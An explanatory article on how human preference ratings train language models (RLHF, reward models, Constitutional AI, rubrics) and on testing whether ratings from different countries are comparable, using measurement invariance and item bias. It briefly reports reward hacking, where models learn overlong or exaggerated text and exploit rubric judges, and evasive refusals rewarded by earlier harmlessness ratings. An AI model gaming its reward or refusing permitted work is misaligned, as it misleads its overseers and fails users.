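# Comparing Ratings of Language Models Across Cultures and Languages

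## How people's judgements train a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns grammar and many facts. At this stage it may still answer a question falsely or rudely, or not answer it at all, because predicting how a web page continues is a different task from helping a person. Developers therefore then train it on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and on written principles such as "be helpful" or "do not offend".

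Training usually combines all the judgements into one signal, even though the people who make them may live in different countries and work in different languages. This is sound only if the judgements are comparable, so that a Brazilian and a German who each give 80 out of 100 for helpfulness hold about the same opinion. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested such assumptions in questionnaires for decades, and their tools also apply to ratings of language models.

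### One answer, from rater to model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so checking recent sources is a good idea. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

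The training data records a preference like this as the question, the two answers and a mark on the preferred one. It doesn't include the rater's reason. Perhaps the rater knew that Ramaphosa was the right name, or perhaps the longer reply just seemed more polite. Developers accept this loss of information because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

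Having people judge every answer that a model produces in training would be slow and expensive, so a second model stands in for them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this process that later work took as its template. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers that GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt (whatever the user types in). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the team collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts. It used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answer that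 the contractors preferred tends to get the higher number.

The last step needs no new human judgements. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model slightly towards answers that score well. This is repeated many times. The team also penalised the language model for drifting far from its earlier self. A reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, and training can push the language model towards answers where the approximation is bad. Liu and colleagues list typical symptoms: repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text that gets a high reward but that people judge to be poor.

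Training on forty people's judgements had a large effect. Contractors preferred answers from a small version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had about the same preferences. But the same agencies supplied both groups, so this agreement mainly shows that the result holds for similar workers.

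Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The most prominent, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs. It still relies on the same formula for how people choose, so the problems with that formula carry over.

### Scores and choices

A person can judge an answer by scoring it on a scale or by picking it over another answer. OpenAI's contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 when evaluating models, and they ranked answers to train the reward model.

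A model can also learn from scores directly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model at the AI company Anthropic. Workers tried to bait a chatbot into saying something harmful, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained a language model to predict that rating from the conversation by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. This training treats every 3 as the same score, even if workers meant different things by it. The company used the predictions to evaluate other models, not as a training reward, but a reward model could be trained the same way.

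Choices need one more step, because a choice is not a number. The standard solution is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward, written $r$, and derives the probability of a choice from the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With equal rewards it would be 50%. In training, developers start from the raters' picks and look for the rewards that make those picks most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is about 1.

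A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, so a single answer's reward means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts choices outside its training data and by the behaviour it produces, rather than by its raw scores.

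### Judging by written principles

People can also write down what they want and leave the judging to a model, as in Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced. Anthropic started with a model that was helpful but would assist with harmful requests. The model answered such requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

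The next stage closely resembles RLHF. A feedback model receives a conversation, two possible answers labelled A and B, and one of 16 principles chosen at random. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B replace a human choice in the reward model's training data. Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. A year later, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value for steering a model.

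Part of the reason for using a short list of principles is that it is far easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels. But the feedback model still has to interpret words such as "polite", presumably using a notion it picked up from its training text, and that notion may fit some users' manners better than others'. Bai and colleagues were aware of a similar problem. They wrote that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought that later versions should involve more stakeholders and suit the location where the model is used.

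### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that such a check gives the same result every time and requires almost no resources. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

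Many developers now use rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats rubrics as a third kind of reward, alongside human feedback and checked answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports work in which combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. Models can learn to exploit rubrics too. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the version from before training.

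People still help train language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and states that the later training stages aim for the values in a written constitution. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of human choices across tasks and languages, with a sentence or two of justification from the rater. Liu and colleagues regard checked rewards as a complement to human feedback, which they think remains necessary for subjective tasks. If anything, this makes comparing cultures more pressing. Developers still need people's opinions on tone, tact and offence, and those may well depend on where the rater grew up, whereas whether code passes its tests does not.

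### What a rating of "helpful" measures

People can directly observe an answer's length but not its helpfulness. Measurement researchers call a quality like helpfulness a construct, and they call an observable response that they take as a sign of it an indicator. "80 out of 100" and "I prefer answer A" are both indicators of helpfulness.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use socioeconomic status to show the gap between a concept and its indicator. A researcher who uses income as the indicator assumes that income tracks status closely enough and that the income figures are right. Even measuring height with a ruler requires decisions about shoes and hair. Their most useful example for ratings compares two kinds of error in measuring height. If someone measures a person many times with a decent ruler, the errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. On dating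 websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so a comparison of men with women comes out wrong however many profiles are collected. Similarly, if errors in ratings vary systematically by country, recruiting a thousand raters in each country would not remove them.

Annotators may disagree about what "helpful" means before they rate anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, imagine one annotator who takes the word to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive and a third who takes it to mean actionable. Given a message from someone who has just lost a job, the first might favour a full account of unemployment benefits and the second a few kind sentences. Both could be sincere, and each could make the same choice again a month later, so repeating the question would not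 reveal that they interpret the word differently.

Developers try to close the gap with instructions. The instructions to workers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), for example, define helpfulness as how well an answer "directly and correctly addresses the question", stays on topic and gives useful information. This definition leans towards the informative reading, but workers still have to decide what counts as useful.

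Instructions to workers can affect their ratings a good deal. Anthropic previously asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. When it later told them to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, the harmlessness gap between two of its models was much smaller than before. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the new wording, but Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers, so the evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI's team stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because that required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

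### Treating raters as interchangeable

The Bradley–Terry formula has a reward for each answer but no term for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues explain that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. When two raters disagree, the formula treats the disagreement as chance, as if either could have chosen differently on another day.

A common refinement gives each rater a reliability, written $\beta$, which multiplies the gap between the rewards. In the example above, a rater with $\beta = 2$ would pick A about 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.5$ about 62%. This accounts for careless raters but not for careful raters who want different things. Everybody is still assumed to share the same underlying ranking, so a person who reliably prefers B looks like a person making mistakes. Personalised reward models remove this assumption by letting the rewards vary between people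 or groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept the simple assumption as a reasonable approximation when raters understand the quality being rated in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that captures those views without systematic distortion. They think many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, and the question about the South African president may be one of them.

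OpenAI's contractors also seem fairly interchangeable, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if a rater were replaced by one from another country. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. However, OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so disagreement on those comparisons can't be measured.

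One trained model may serve users in many countries. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude as multilingual, typically answering in the user's language. If most raters come from one place, or if one group interprets "respectful" in its own way, the habits a model learns from their ratings also affect users who had no part in the rating. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that project managers and clients often decide which values the labelling should prioritise, while annotators supply the judgements that developers then call human preferences.

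Suppose equal numbers of raters in Brazil and Germany score one answer for helpfulness, and the average is 80 in Brazil and 65 in Germany. A reward model that fits these scores by squared error, without data on the raters' countries, is trained towards 72.5. That could be a fair compromise between two populations who value the answer differently, or it could be an average of two numbers that measure different things. What can we conclude from the difference between the two countries' scores?

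## Why ratings from two countries can differ

A developer who knows only that the averages are 80 and 65 can conclude almost nothing about what Brazilians and Germans want. At least five situations would produce these averages, and the developer should respond differently to each. Suppose the answer was for someone who had just lost a job. It explains unemployment benefits in detail, suggests looking for work in another city and adds one polite line of sympathy. The facts about the two countries in this example are invented.

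### Five ways to get 80 and 65

The two groups may want different things. Everyone takes "helpful" to mean that the advice leaves the person better off, but more Germans than Brazilians think moving away from one's family for a job is a mistake. The developer should then represent both views, for instance by having the model lay out both options, or at least report a separate average for each group instead of the combined 72.5.

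Suppose instead that people in both countries agree about the answer and, if asked about each quality separately, would rate it 80 for information and 65 for emotional support. But Brazilians take "helpful" to mean informative and Germans take it to mean supportive, so Brazilians rate the answer 80 and Germans rate it 65. The developer should fix the question, perhaps by asking about one quality at a time, which would remove the gap. A developer who mistook the gap for a difference in values might build a matter-of-fact model for Brazil and a consoling one for Germany, although both populations want the same thing.

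Germans might also share the Brazilians' opinion but score every answer 15 points lower because they reserve the highest scores for exceptional answers. Adding 15 points to the German scores would correct this, but the developer needs independent evidence that Germans score this way. Shifting each country's scores until the averages match would also erase any real difference in satisfaction.

Ratings from two countries can also differ because the raters scored different answers. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own questions, so people from two countries mostly rated different conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about them. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if men and women judged every answer identically. Researchers can address this by having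 both groups score the same answers or by comparing only conversations about the same topic. Differences can remain even then, as Kirk and colleagues found between people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

Finally, some raters may have no opinion. Suppose everyone with an opinion gives the answer a score of 80, in both countries, but half the Germans have none and leave the slider in the middle, at 50. The German average is then (80 + 50) / 2 = 65. PRISM's scores do cluster at 50, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to people not moving the slider. The developer should discard such scores or give them less weight. Random variation matters less in a large sample. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points in either direction, the difference between two averages of 300 raters each typically varies by only about 1.6 points, compared with about 9 for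 ten raters each.

Several causes can operate at once and cancel each other out. If Germans liked the answer 15 points more than Brazilians did but scored everything 15 points lower, both countries would average 80, and researchers would have no obvious reason to investigate.

### Construct, method and item bias

Psychologists met this problem when they used questionnaires from one country in another. *Translating Tests* (1996), a set of guidelines for that work, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Construct bias means that the quality being measured itself differs between the groups. Method bias comes from how people administer the test. Item bias often comes from a poor translation, such as a badly chosen word. Van de Vijver's *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* distinguishes them by whether the disturbing factor is in the construct, the instrument as a whole or particular items.

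A standard example of construct bias is filial piety, the quality of being a good son or daughter. The Chinese idea includes looking after one's parents in their old age, while Western ideas tend to be narrower. A questionnaire built around the narrower idea would miss part of what Chinese respondents mean, however good the translation.

*Determining Equivalence of Measures Across Cultures*, following Van de Vijver and Tanzer, divides method bias into sample, instrument and administration bias. For example, if a company recruited students in Brazil and pensioners in Germany, the 15-point difference could reflect age rather than country.

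In ratings of language models, the instrument is the slider with its question and instructions, and each answer that people score is an item. The Germans who read "helpful" as supportive are a case of construct bias, and their habit of scoring low would be method bias. A translation that makes one answer sound rude in German would be item bias, which distorts the comparison for that answer only. The comparison is meant to find differences in values, so those aren't bias. The scheme is less useful when the two groups scored entirely different answers, because there is no common item to examine. It also compares groups, so it doesn't directly test whether a particular person has an opinion.

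*Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* requires evidence that bias is absent before any comparison between cultures. By that standard, anyone who interprets the 15 points as a difference of opinion must first show that bias does not explain them.

### Validity before aggregation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard RLHF assumes that people have preferences between answers, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that combining raters recovers the truth when they disagree. Researchers in the growing literature on "pluralistic alignment" already dispute the third assumption, arguing that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, which are more basic and concern the individual rater.

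In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on many policy questions, many people's answers barely correlated with their own answers to the same question at another time. He concluded that these people had no stable opinion but had answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes.

People also form preferences while answering. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people hold many considerations about a question and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Preferences formed this way can be sincere at the time and still change with the wording of the question.

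The remaining premise concerns the meaning of "helpful", which raters may understand as informative, supportive or actionable even when developers define it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that validity, meaning whether a rater's response measures what it is supposed to measure, comes logically before aggregation. No method of averaging can recover a preference that nobody had. If some raters score answers for information and others score them for comfort, the average measures neither quality.

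The conclusion seems right, but the premise about constructed preferences needs qualifying. No rater has a stored opinion of an answer a model has just written, so all these judgements are constructed in some sense, as are those of ordinary users. The relevant test is whether the rater would judge about the same way again if nothing relevant had changed. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this, since they call the signal in constructed preferences weak rather than absent and ask developers to check validity before aggregating, or at least alongside it.

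### What a repeat test can't detect

An obvious check is to ask the same person again. Write the rater's two scores for one answer as

$$x_1 = m + s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = m + s + e_2$$

where $m$ is how good the answer is in the rater's own sense of the word, $s$ is the rater's habit of scoring high or low, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are chance. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$x_1 - x_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

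Repeat tests compare a rater's scores with the same rater's earlier scores, so they don't reveal how the rater understood the question or tends to use the scale. A German rater who scores an answer 65 for how comforting it is, and does the same a month later, is perfectly consistent but has never rated the information in it. Repeat tests can therefore expose missing or unsettled opinions, but they can't show whether raters in two countries understood the question alike. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this requires other methods, such as statistical comparisons of how different groups score the same items, or interviews about how raters understood the criterion.

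### Repeated scores in PRISM

PRISM included no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find near-duplicates in it that the same person had scored. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 such pairs, or about 20%.

The 20% probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers as well as identical questions, so in the rest the rater may have noticed a real difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own pairs. That figure can't come from the same 683 pairs, because in an earlier version of their table only 103 raters, about 27%, had any conflict at all, which would make the median zero. The 56% is much closer to the result in an appendix, where the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs,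 55% of them in conflict. They don't explain why this set is so much larger, but it may have been matched on questions alone and so include different answers to the same question, which raters have good reason to score differently.

A stricter test used only the 44 conflicts in which the question, the answer and the model were all the same. These conflicts fell into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores | Proposed treatment |
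|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | The model only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees that a leader of an insurrection isn't a good person: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

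The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 conflicts, not of PRISM's ratings. The researchers picked these cases because the scores disagreed, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among consistent responses. They also relied on a good deal of judgement to sort the cases. They classed all 18 conflicts over generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they had used the content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so the pattern is partly a result of how they sorted the cases.

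Some identical replies may have received different scores because of how raters used the sliders. After the opening turn, PRISM asked participants to score two answers from the same model at each step. If the model produced the same text twice, a rater may have seen both copies on the screen. A rater who moved one slider to the top and ignored the other would leave scores of 100 and 50, and one rater gave exactly these scores to two copies of a polite reply to a thank-you. Converse's respondents answered months apart, whereas the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average.

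Newer data suggest that people's general wishes are steadier than their individual scores. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% made edits, mostly small ones. The participants also talked to four models, then scored and ranked the conversations. Their scores and rankings put the same model first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants did have opinions, but their two reports of the same experience often disagreed, even within one session.

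### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Because all of them were based in the United States, their ratings can't show how countries differ, but they can show how much the wording matters.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In those three, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair consists of two differently worded requests for how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Across all raters, the two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7. That gap is almost exactly the same as the one between the imaginary Brazilians and Germans, but here the same Americans scored both versions. Some raters may have seen a real difference, since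 one version mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other mentions maximising power. Even so, if rewording a prompt in English can change its average score by 15 points, translating it might too.

The overall figure for PluriHarms is misleading. It counts 240 of 673 paired scores (36%) as conflicts because they differ by at least 15 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of the seven prompt pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 conflicts come from raters who correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score.

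To study the consequences, they used another measure of inconsistency. They divided the variance of a rater's scores for all prompts on one theme, such as child harm, by the variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. They interpreted a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. However, Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so a rater can get a high ratio by doing the job well, for example by giving a harmless question about children 10 and a request for help with abuse 95. A rater who gives everything about children 90 gets a low ratio. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average.

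Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small rating teams by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report in the main text that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority labels. In the appendix, however, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure apparently adds the two results, since 28 of 150 is just under 18.7%. They also don't report how many labels would flip if they kept a random half of the raters. Some surely would, because borderline prompts were decided by only five votes.

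The paper, including its appendices, contains no test of measurement invariance, which is whether people from different groups who judge an answer alike also score it alike. This is its biggest gap for comparing countries. Its data show that individuals sometimes contradict themselves, but the claim that groups understand "helpful" differently is based on earlier psychological research and imagined raters.

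### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models could handle these problems, for example by giving each rater separate parameters. They reply that the types of response need different treatment, which extra parameters can't supply, and that inconsistency skews harm scores towards leniency instead of scattering them evenly. The first point is convincing. Suppose a developer adds a term that lowers all German scores by 15. The term fits equally well whether Germans are strict or dislike the answers, so the developer can't tell from a good fit whether to remove those 15 points or keep them. The second point is weaker because it depends on the doubtful variance ratio, and a model with a separate offset for each rater could represent lenient raters anyway.

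Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. However, they give no figures for the attention checks. Carelessness explains some of the PRISM cases at least as well as a missing opinion does, especially those with greetings and untouched sliders. It explains the results for the reactor prompts less well, because careless clicking should scatter scores in both directions, and the average score on those prompts shifted.

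Cost is the most practical objection. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250, a modest price for finding raters who answer at random. But repeating items can't detect differences in what the ratings mean. For that, they recommend recruiting raters from distinct groups, testing whether the same items work differently for them, and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria. They estimate that this level of checking, which also includes longer retests, costs roughly twice as much as ordinary annotation. A developer who wants to know what the 15-point difference between Brazil and Germany means will need at least the group comparison, however consistent each rater is.

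## What must be equal before scores can be compared

The averages of 80 in Brazil and 65 in Germany are comparable if a Brazilian and a German who think equally well of an answer are equally likely to give it any particular score. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and the psychometrician William Meredith gave it its standard definition in 1993. Write $x$ for the score, $\eta$ for the rater's underlying judgement and $g$ for the rater's group:

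$$P(x \mid \eta, g) = P(x \mid \eta)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know what a rater thinks of the answer, knowing the rater's country doesn't help predict the score. Average scores can still differ between countries. If Germans like an answer less than Brazilians do, they will score it lower, and invariance holds as long as a Brazilian with the same low opinion would score it just as low.

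Researchers can't observe $\eta$, so they can't check this equation directly. Instead, they assume a simple model of how judgements turn into scores, then test whether the same version of it fits every group.

### Intercepts and loadings

The usual choice is the factor model. In words, a score is an intercept, plus a loading times the underlying judgement, plus error. For rater $i$ in group $g$ and item $j$ (here, one question about the answer, such as whether it dealt with what the user asked):

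$$x_{ij} = \tau_j^{(g)} + \lambda_j^{(g)}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The intercept $\tau$ is the average score raters give when their judgement is zero. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the score rises for each unit of judgement. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else and averages to zero.

Suppose country A has an intercept of 40 and a loading of 10, while country B has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 5.

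| Underlying judgement | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 |

If raters in both countries judge an answer to be a 4, the average scores are 80 in A and 70 in B. A developer who compares them will conclude that people in A like the answer more, although the two populations agree. If both groups judge a bad answer to be a 0, people in B would seem easier to please. Equal averages can also hide a real difference, since an average of 70 means a judgement of 3 in A and 4 in B.

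Adding 10 points to every score from B would correct the comparison where people's judgement is 4 but make it wrong where their judgement is 2. Comparing changes in scores doesn't help either. If a new version of the model raises everyone's judgement from 2 to 4, scores rise by 20 points in A and 10 in B, and the developer will think the update pleased people in A twice as much as people in B.

Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, each including the ones before it. In its section on cross-cultural measurement, *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* explains what each level permits.

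| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which construct | The structure of the construct |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average judgements |

Countries A and B fail at the metric level. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* explains that unequal loadings mean the countries use different units, as if one measured length in centimetres and the other in inches. If B's loading were 10 and its intercept stayed at 50, the countries would reach the metric level but not the scalar one. Their scores would be like temperatures in Kelvin and Celsius, which have degrees of the same size but different zeros. A 20-point rise would mean the same in both countries, but a score of 80 would not.

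Some studies also test a fourth level, strict invariance, which requires the errors to have the same variance in every group. Meredith's definition implies this requirement because it covers the whole distribution of scores, but comparing averages doesn't require strict invariance.

### Testing several countries at once

The standard test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Suppose raters in both countries answer four questions about how useful a response was. If all four reflect one judgement, raters who give a high score on one will tend to give high scores on the others, and the strength of these connections shows how large the loadings are. The researcher first fits a model with the same structure in both countries but lets all the numbers differ. Next the researcher forces the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, the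 countries probably differ in whatever the researcher has just made equal.

The oldest criterion is a chi-square test, which in large samples rejects models over trivial differences. Researchers therefore mostly rely on other measures of fit:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want about 0.95 or more.
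- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity. Lower is better, and 0.08 is a common limit.
- The standardised root mean residual (SRMR) summarises the gaps between the correlations in the data and those that the model implies. Its usual limit is also about 0.08.

To judge each step between levels, many researchers use limits that Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives them as a change of no more than 0.01 in CFI and 0.015 in RMSEA. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) doubles both limits for the metric step and keeps them unchanged for the scalar step.

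These are rules of thumb, and a result can depend on a modelling choice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a scale of attitudes to military AI, tested in nine countries. The scale failed at the scalar step when the researchers treated its items as signs of a single attitude (CFI fell by 0.015), but just passed when they split the items between two related attitudes (CFI fell by 0.009).

### A failure in 22 countries

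In *Context Matters*, Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026) tested nine questions from the 2017 European Values Study. About 36,000 people in 22 countries, all EU members at the time, had rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were about the living conditions of various groups. The researchers treated three of the questions, about Europeans, immigrants and "all humans all over the world", as measures of one attitude, global solidarity. The other six measured concern for people nearby and for groups such as the elderly.

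| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.972 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Metric | 0.965 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| Scalar | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.102 |

Requiring the loadings to be equal across countries barely changed the model's fit. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered CFI by 0.069, almost seven times Chen's limit of 0.01, so the countries' averages weren't comparable.

The three questions about global solidarity accounted for most of the problems in comparing countries. In Great Britain, the intercept should be an estimated 0.62 points lower for Europeans and 0.51 points higher for all humans. This means a British respondent would express less concern for Europeans, and more for humanity, than someone elsewhere with the same overall solidarity. Danes gave lower scores than the model predicted for Europeans and higher ones for immigrants, while Hungarians did the reverse.

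Lomazzi and colleagues suspect that people understood the words differently. "Europeans" might mean EU citizens or people in neighbouring countries, and "immigrants" might call to mind workers in one country and refugees in another. The researchers found, for example, that the intercept for Europeans was higher in countries where people felt closer to Europe.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody asked the respondents whom they had in mind. People who feel close to Europe may care more about Europeans in particular. That would be a real opinion, but in a model with a single attitude called global solidarity, it can only appear as a failure of invariance. A failed test therefore shows that something other than the assumed construct affects the scores, but finding out what it is requires other evidence, such as the interviews that Lomazzi and colleagues recommend.

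### Ordered categories and single items

The factor model treats scores as continuous, which is reasonable for a slider from 0 to 100 but less so for five boxes. For ordered categories, researchers assume that a rater's judgement lies on a continuous line and that thresholds divide the line into boxes. Someone in A might tick the top box once their judgement passes 3, and someone in B only once it passes 4. If both were at 3.5, the rater in A would give a 5 and the rater in B a 4. Scalar invariance here requires equal thresholds. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), loadings were generally comparable between racial groups but thresholds often were not.

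Researchers can also examine one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same underlying judgement score it differently depending on their group. Since the judgement is hidden, a simple test matches people on their total score over all the items. For ordered answers, the researcher can fit a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(x \ge k)}{P(x < k)} = a_k + b_1 S + b_2 G + b_3 SG$$

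Here $k$ is a category, $S$ is the total score and $G$ is 0 for one country and 1 for the other. If $b_2$ and $b_3$ are both zero, people with the same total score answer the item alike in both countries. If only $b_2$ differs from zero, people in one country score the item higher at every total score, which researchers call uniform differential item functioning. If $b_3$ differs from zero, the gap changes with the total score, as it does between countries A and B above.

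An older method for yes-or-no items, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts people into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of a "yes" within each band and combines the results. It is easy to use, but it can miss a gap that changes direction between bands, because the opposite differences cancel out. In a third approach, based on item response theory, researchers draw a curve for each group showing how likely people at each level of the measured trait are to give a certain answer, then measure the area between the curves.

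Such differences can arise without translation. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (2018) describes a comparison of personality questionnaires in the United States and the Philippines in which almost 40% of the items functioned differently, although both groups answered in English.

### When only some items fail

If one of four items works differently across countries, researchers can assume partial invariance, letting that item's intercept or loading vary by country while keeping those of the other three equal across countries. The three stable items give the countries a common scale on which researchers can compare averages.

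The researcher still has to know which items are stable. If two items make Germans look more satisfied and the other two make them look less so, we can't tell from the scores alone which pair is biased. Lomazzi and colleagues didn't try partial invariance because only one stable item remained for global solidarity. The comparison would have depended on that item, with no second item to check it against.

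Approximate invariance also relaxes the requirement, by allowing many small differences. In the most common version, alignment, a program starts from the configural model and searches for the averages and spreads of the underlying judgement that make intercepts and loadings as similar as possible across countries. It then lists the parameters that still differ noticeably. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén, who developed the method, first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of parameters are on that list, and later accepted higher shares.

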